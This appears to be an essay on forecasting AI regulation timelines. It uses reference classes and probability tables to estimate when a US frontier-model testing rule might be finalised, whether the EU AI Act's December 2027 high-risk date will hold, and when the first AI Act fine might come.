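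These are final forecasts, made when most of the uncertainty had gone. By May 2024, anyone could look up when ministers would vote on the AI Act. The forecasts are weak evidence of how well the same people would have done two years ahead, when a company would want a forecast.

One longer-range question, still open, asks whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will require safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The forecast was 35% when Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) listed it as a related question, and 25% in October 2025. Both figures now look low. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

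### A US testing rule ordered in January 2027

Suppose Congress passes a law ordering a federal agency to write a rule on testing frontier models, and the president signs it on January 20, 2027, exactly two years before the next inauguration. That date keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is optimistic. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and it is still a discussion draft.

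The quick estimate adds the median time for the Interior Department to propose a rule that Congress had ordered (about 13 months) to the median time for a contested rule to become final (about a year). The 25-month total puts the final rule in late February 2029, a month after the inauguration.

That sum is too short, because medians of separate stages don't add up to the median of the whole. If the proposal is equally likely to take 6, 13 or 48 months, and the final rule another 6, 12 or 24, the medians are 13 and 12 months, which add up to 25. But the median of the nine equally likely totals is 30 months, because a slow first stage can add years while a fast one saves only a few months.

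The Interior Department's record has this long tail. Of the laws that required a rule, the department proposed one for half within a year, but for only about 60% within four years. The endangered species rules are the closest match for the second stage. Of those, 60% were final within a year of the proposal and 85% within two years. If events fall evenly within each period, the chance of a final rule by January 20, 2029 is as follows.

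| When the agency proposes the rule | Chance | Chance it is then final by January 20, 2029 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first year | 50% | 72.5% | 36% |
| In the second year | 3% | 30% | 1% |
| Later or never | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | 37% |

The 72.5% is halfway between 60% and 85%, because a rule proposed in the first year has between one and two years left. Assuming the slowest proposals finish within four years, the chance of a final rule does not reach 50% until spring 2030.

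A change of president or a lawsuit could also stop the rule. This forecast assumes a 50% chance that the other party wins the presidency and, if it does, a 20% chance that the new administration abandons an unfinished rule. The earlier assumption was 80% for rules without a statutory deadline, but agencies seldom withdraw rules that have one. For lawsuits, the forecast keeps the earlier 30% chance of cancellation.

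| Step | Final before the inauguration | Final later, by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency finishes the rule | 37% | 22% |
| New administration does not abandon it | 37% | 20% |
| No court cancels it | 26% | 14% |

The chance that Congress's order produces a lasting rule within six years is therefore about 40%. If courts cancelled only 18% of such rules, the chance would be 47%. Almost any rule finished before the handover would still be in court on that day, so the next administration would decide how hard to defend it.

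The choice of reference class matters more than any of these adjustments. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, is a natural alternative to the Interior Department's laws because it ordered agencies to write rules on technical subjects that a rich industry was fighting over. The law firm Davis Polk tracked those rules. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) gives the firm's projection for the first anniversary, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *Worth Noting* and beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013) reproduce later counts. The last two rows come from Davis Polk's own *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* for the end of 2015 and its *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

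| Date | Months since the law | Required rules that were final |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 12 | 49 of about 400 (12%) |
| May 2012 | 21 | 108 of 398 (27%) |
| July 2013 | 36 | 158 of 398 (40%) |
| December 2015 | 65 | 267 of 390 (68%) |
| July 2016 | 72 | 274 of 390 (70%) |

By interpolation, about 29% of the rules were final after two years, and half after just under four. After six years, agencies still had not proposed 80 of them. Davis Polk's count of final rules is higher than the one Wu quotes, which was only 224 in 2023. The two presumably define a required rule differently.

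The fastest plausible reference class is the 361 large rules that the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* timed from their first listing in the Unified Agenda. If the agency listed the testing rule as soon as the law passed, and the rule took the median 401 days, it would be final in February 2028.

| Reference class | Final by January 20, 2029 | Final by then and not cancelled in court | Even chance of a final rule |
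|---|---|---|---|
| All large rules (Cato Institute) | 57% | 40% | February 2028 |
| Interior Department orders, then endangered species rules | 37% | 26% | Spring 2030 |
| Dodd-Frank rules (Davis Polk) | 29% | 20% | Late 2030 |

The 57% is calculated as if the rules that took one to five years were spread evenly over that period. The rules behind that figure probably moved faster than a testing rule would, since many were routine payment rules. Dodd-Frank is probably too slow a comparison, since it gave agencies about 400 rules to write at once, while an AI law would order a handful. A reasonable estimate is a one-in-three chance of a final rule before the inauguration, and about a one-in-four chance of a final rule by then that also survives in court.

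That estimate could change a lot depending on which agency gets the job. When agencies had finished 208 of the Dodd-Frank rules, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had finished 50 of its 60 and the SEC 42 of its 95, according to Dodd-Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*. All three AI bills would give the work to a new regulator, which would first have to hire people, as California's privacy agency did. If the regulator began with an advance notice, the 4.4-year average that Public Citizen found for large rules would suggest a rule in mid-2031. But if Congress let the regulator skip the proposal, as export law lets BIS do, a binding rule could arrive by summer 2027.

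### Whether the EU's December 2027 date will hold

The EU's duties for high-risk AI in listed uses, such as hiring, are due to start on December 2, 2027. Their estimated chance of starting on time differs across three reference classes.

| Reference class | Dates that held | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates in EU digital laws | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Dates that authorities had already postponed once | 3 of 6 | 50% |
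| Duties that rely on harmonised standards | 1 of 3 | 33% |

Among EU digital laws, the GDPR, the DMA, the DSA, the AI Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models all started on time, but the connected-device duties and the AI Act's high-risk duties did not. Among dates already postponed once, the connected-device date and the FAA's two drone dates held. Colorado and New York City moved theirs again, and a court cancelled the click-to-cancel rule.

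Few of these duties rely on standards, but those that do are the best evidence for the forecast. Both original dates moved when the standards were missing, and the second date for connected devices held once companies had them. A forecast for December 2027 should therefore start with an estimate of when the AI standards will arrive.

| When the Commission cites most of the standards | Chance | Chance the date then holds | Result |
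|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2027 | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| July to November 2027 | 30% | 65% | 19.5% |
| Later | 45% | 40% | 18% |
| Total | | | 60% |

All the inputs here are judgments. The first standard took a year from public draft to citation, and the others were still in development in October 2026, so citation by June 2027 would need the shortened procedure to work well. The last row is as high as 40%, even though the date moved in 2026, because moving it again requires another law. The last amendment took almost eight months, so the Commission would have to propose a new one by about April 2027. If it hasn't done so by early summer, the chance that the date holds rises to perhaps 90%.

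National authorities are the other weak point. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated theirs, according to the news site Forkast. The duties would still start without these authorities, as happened under the DSA, but no one could enforce them.

A 60% chance of another delay is a poor reason for a company to wait, because if the delay doesn't come, the company will have only a few months to build a risk-management system. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* described how companies had worked toward August 2026 until the proposal to move the date left them without legal certainty.

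### When the first AI Act fine might come

The likeliest first fine concerns general-purpose models, since the Commission may soon open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

Adding the waits for the first large fines under the GDPR, the DMA and the DSA to August 2026 gives dates from April 2027 to November 2028. The early dates are very unlikely, because no case is open yet and the shortest of the seven platform investigations took 13 months. Counting from the opening of a case makes more sense. If one opens in January 2027, the two fast DMA cases imply a fine in February 2028, the median of all seven implies January 2029, and the median of Ireland's three privacy cases implies September 2029. The Commission's cases are a closer match than Ireland's, but its fastest ones came under the DMA, which has a 12-month target.

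The AI Act's research exemption may also prevent the Commission from fining either company. Stanciuc reports that the Commission asked whether the breaches hit any organizations based in the EU, which suggests that it is still working out how strong the case is. The forecast should therefore also include the chance of a fine against another company or by a national authority under the AI Act's bans, which have carried penalties since August 2025.

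| Input | By January 2029 | By January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Case against OpenAI or Anthropic opens by January 2027 | 85% | 85% |
| The case can end in a fine despite the research exemption | 50% | 50% |
| The investigation finishes in time | 57% (4 of 7) | 86% (6 of 7) |
| Fine from this case | 24% | 36% |
| Fine from any other case | 20% | 45% |
| At least one fine | 39% | 65% |

The last row is one minus the chance that neither route leads to a fine, which for January 2029 is 1 − (0.76 × 0.80). The chance of a first fine becomes even around mid-2029. The 85%, the 50% and the row for other cases are guesses, and the 50% affects the forecast most. If the research exemption clearly did not apply and the 50% rose to 90%, the chance of a fine by January 2029 would be 55%.

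The table covers only fines, and an interim order restricting a model could come sooner.

### Choosing a reference class for AI

The chance of a US testing rule before the inauguration ranges from 29% to 57% depending on the reference class, and the chance that the EU's date holds ranges from 33% to 71%. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can therefore pick a class that gives it. The best protection against this is to choose the class before calculating the result, and to publish the results for the rejected classes too.

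In the cases so far, past rules that followed a similar procedure have been better guides to timing than past rules about similar technology. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started on time, while its high-risk duties slipped, although both cover the same technology and are in the same law. The high-risk duties depended on harmonised standards, as did the earlier duties for connected devices such as toys and fitness trackers, which also slipped. In the United States, BIS finished the chip controls, which it issued without a proposal, but not the reporting rule for large AI models, which it had proposed first.

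So a forecaster should look for past rules that match first on legal route, the body writing the rule and the stage it has reached, then on how contested it is, and last on technology. This also makes the reference classes larger, since there are many statutory orders to US agencies and very few AI rules.

### Objections

The most common objection is that no past technology is like AI. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention general-purpose AI, and lawmakers were still fighting over it in the last weeks of negotiations. Such rapid change is a good reason to expect rules to be out of date when they arrive, but a weak reason to expect them sooner, because comment periods, votes and lawsuits take as long for AI as for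 anything else. The AI Act's 38 months were slower than average, partly because the technology changed during the negotiations. The article suggests giving the Commission wide powers to update the Act through delegated acts, which would help if the Commission used them promptly, but it was almost four years late with the hormone criteria.

A second objection, that there are too few cases, is largely right. Five of the seven dates were kept, or 71%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The US counts are much larger, so the forecast of the testing rule rests on better data than the forecast of the EU date. A small set of past cases is still better than none if the forecaster treats it as a starting point and states the range.

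Courts and politics have also changed since researchers collected most of the data. *Loper Bright* made agencies easier to beat in court, and new administrations now discard more of their predecessors' work. These changes have made rules less likely to survive once final, but they have barely affected how long rules take to write. In Revesz's figures, the EPA's median time from proposal to final rule fell by less than two months between 2016 and 2024. A forecaster should therefore take durations from the long record and cancellation rates from the last few years.

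Hammond's point about crises is the hardest to answer, because US agencies and EU lawmakers did act very fast during the pandemic. But a forecast can account for crises. If the chance of an AI disaster that frightens Congress into action is 15% each year, it is about 28% over two years. If such a crisis would raise the chance of a final testing rule by January 2029 from 37% to 80%, the overall chance becomes 28% × 80% + 72% × 37%, or 49%.

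That is a large change, and the 15% is hard to defend or refute. Not every alarming incident counts as a crisis. Months after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026, Congress had three serious bills but had passed none, and the strongest would delay most of its measures by 18 months.
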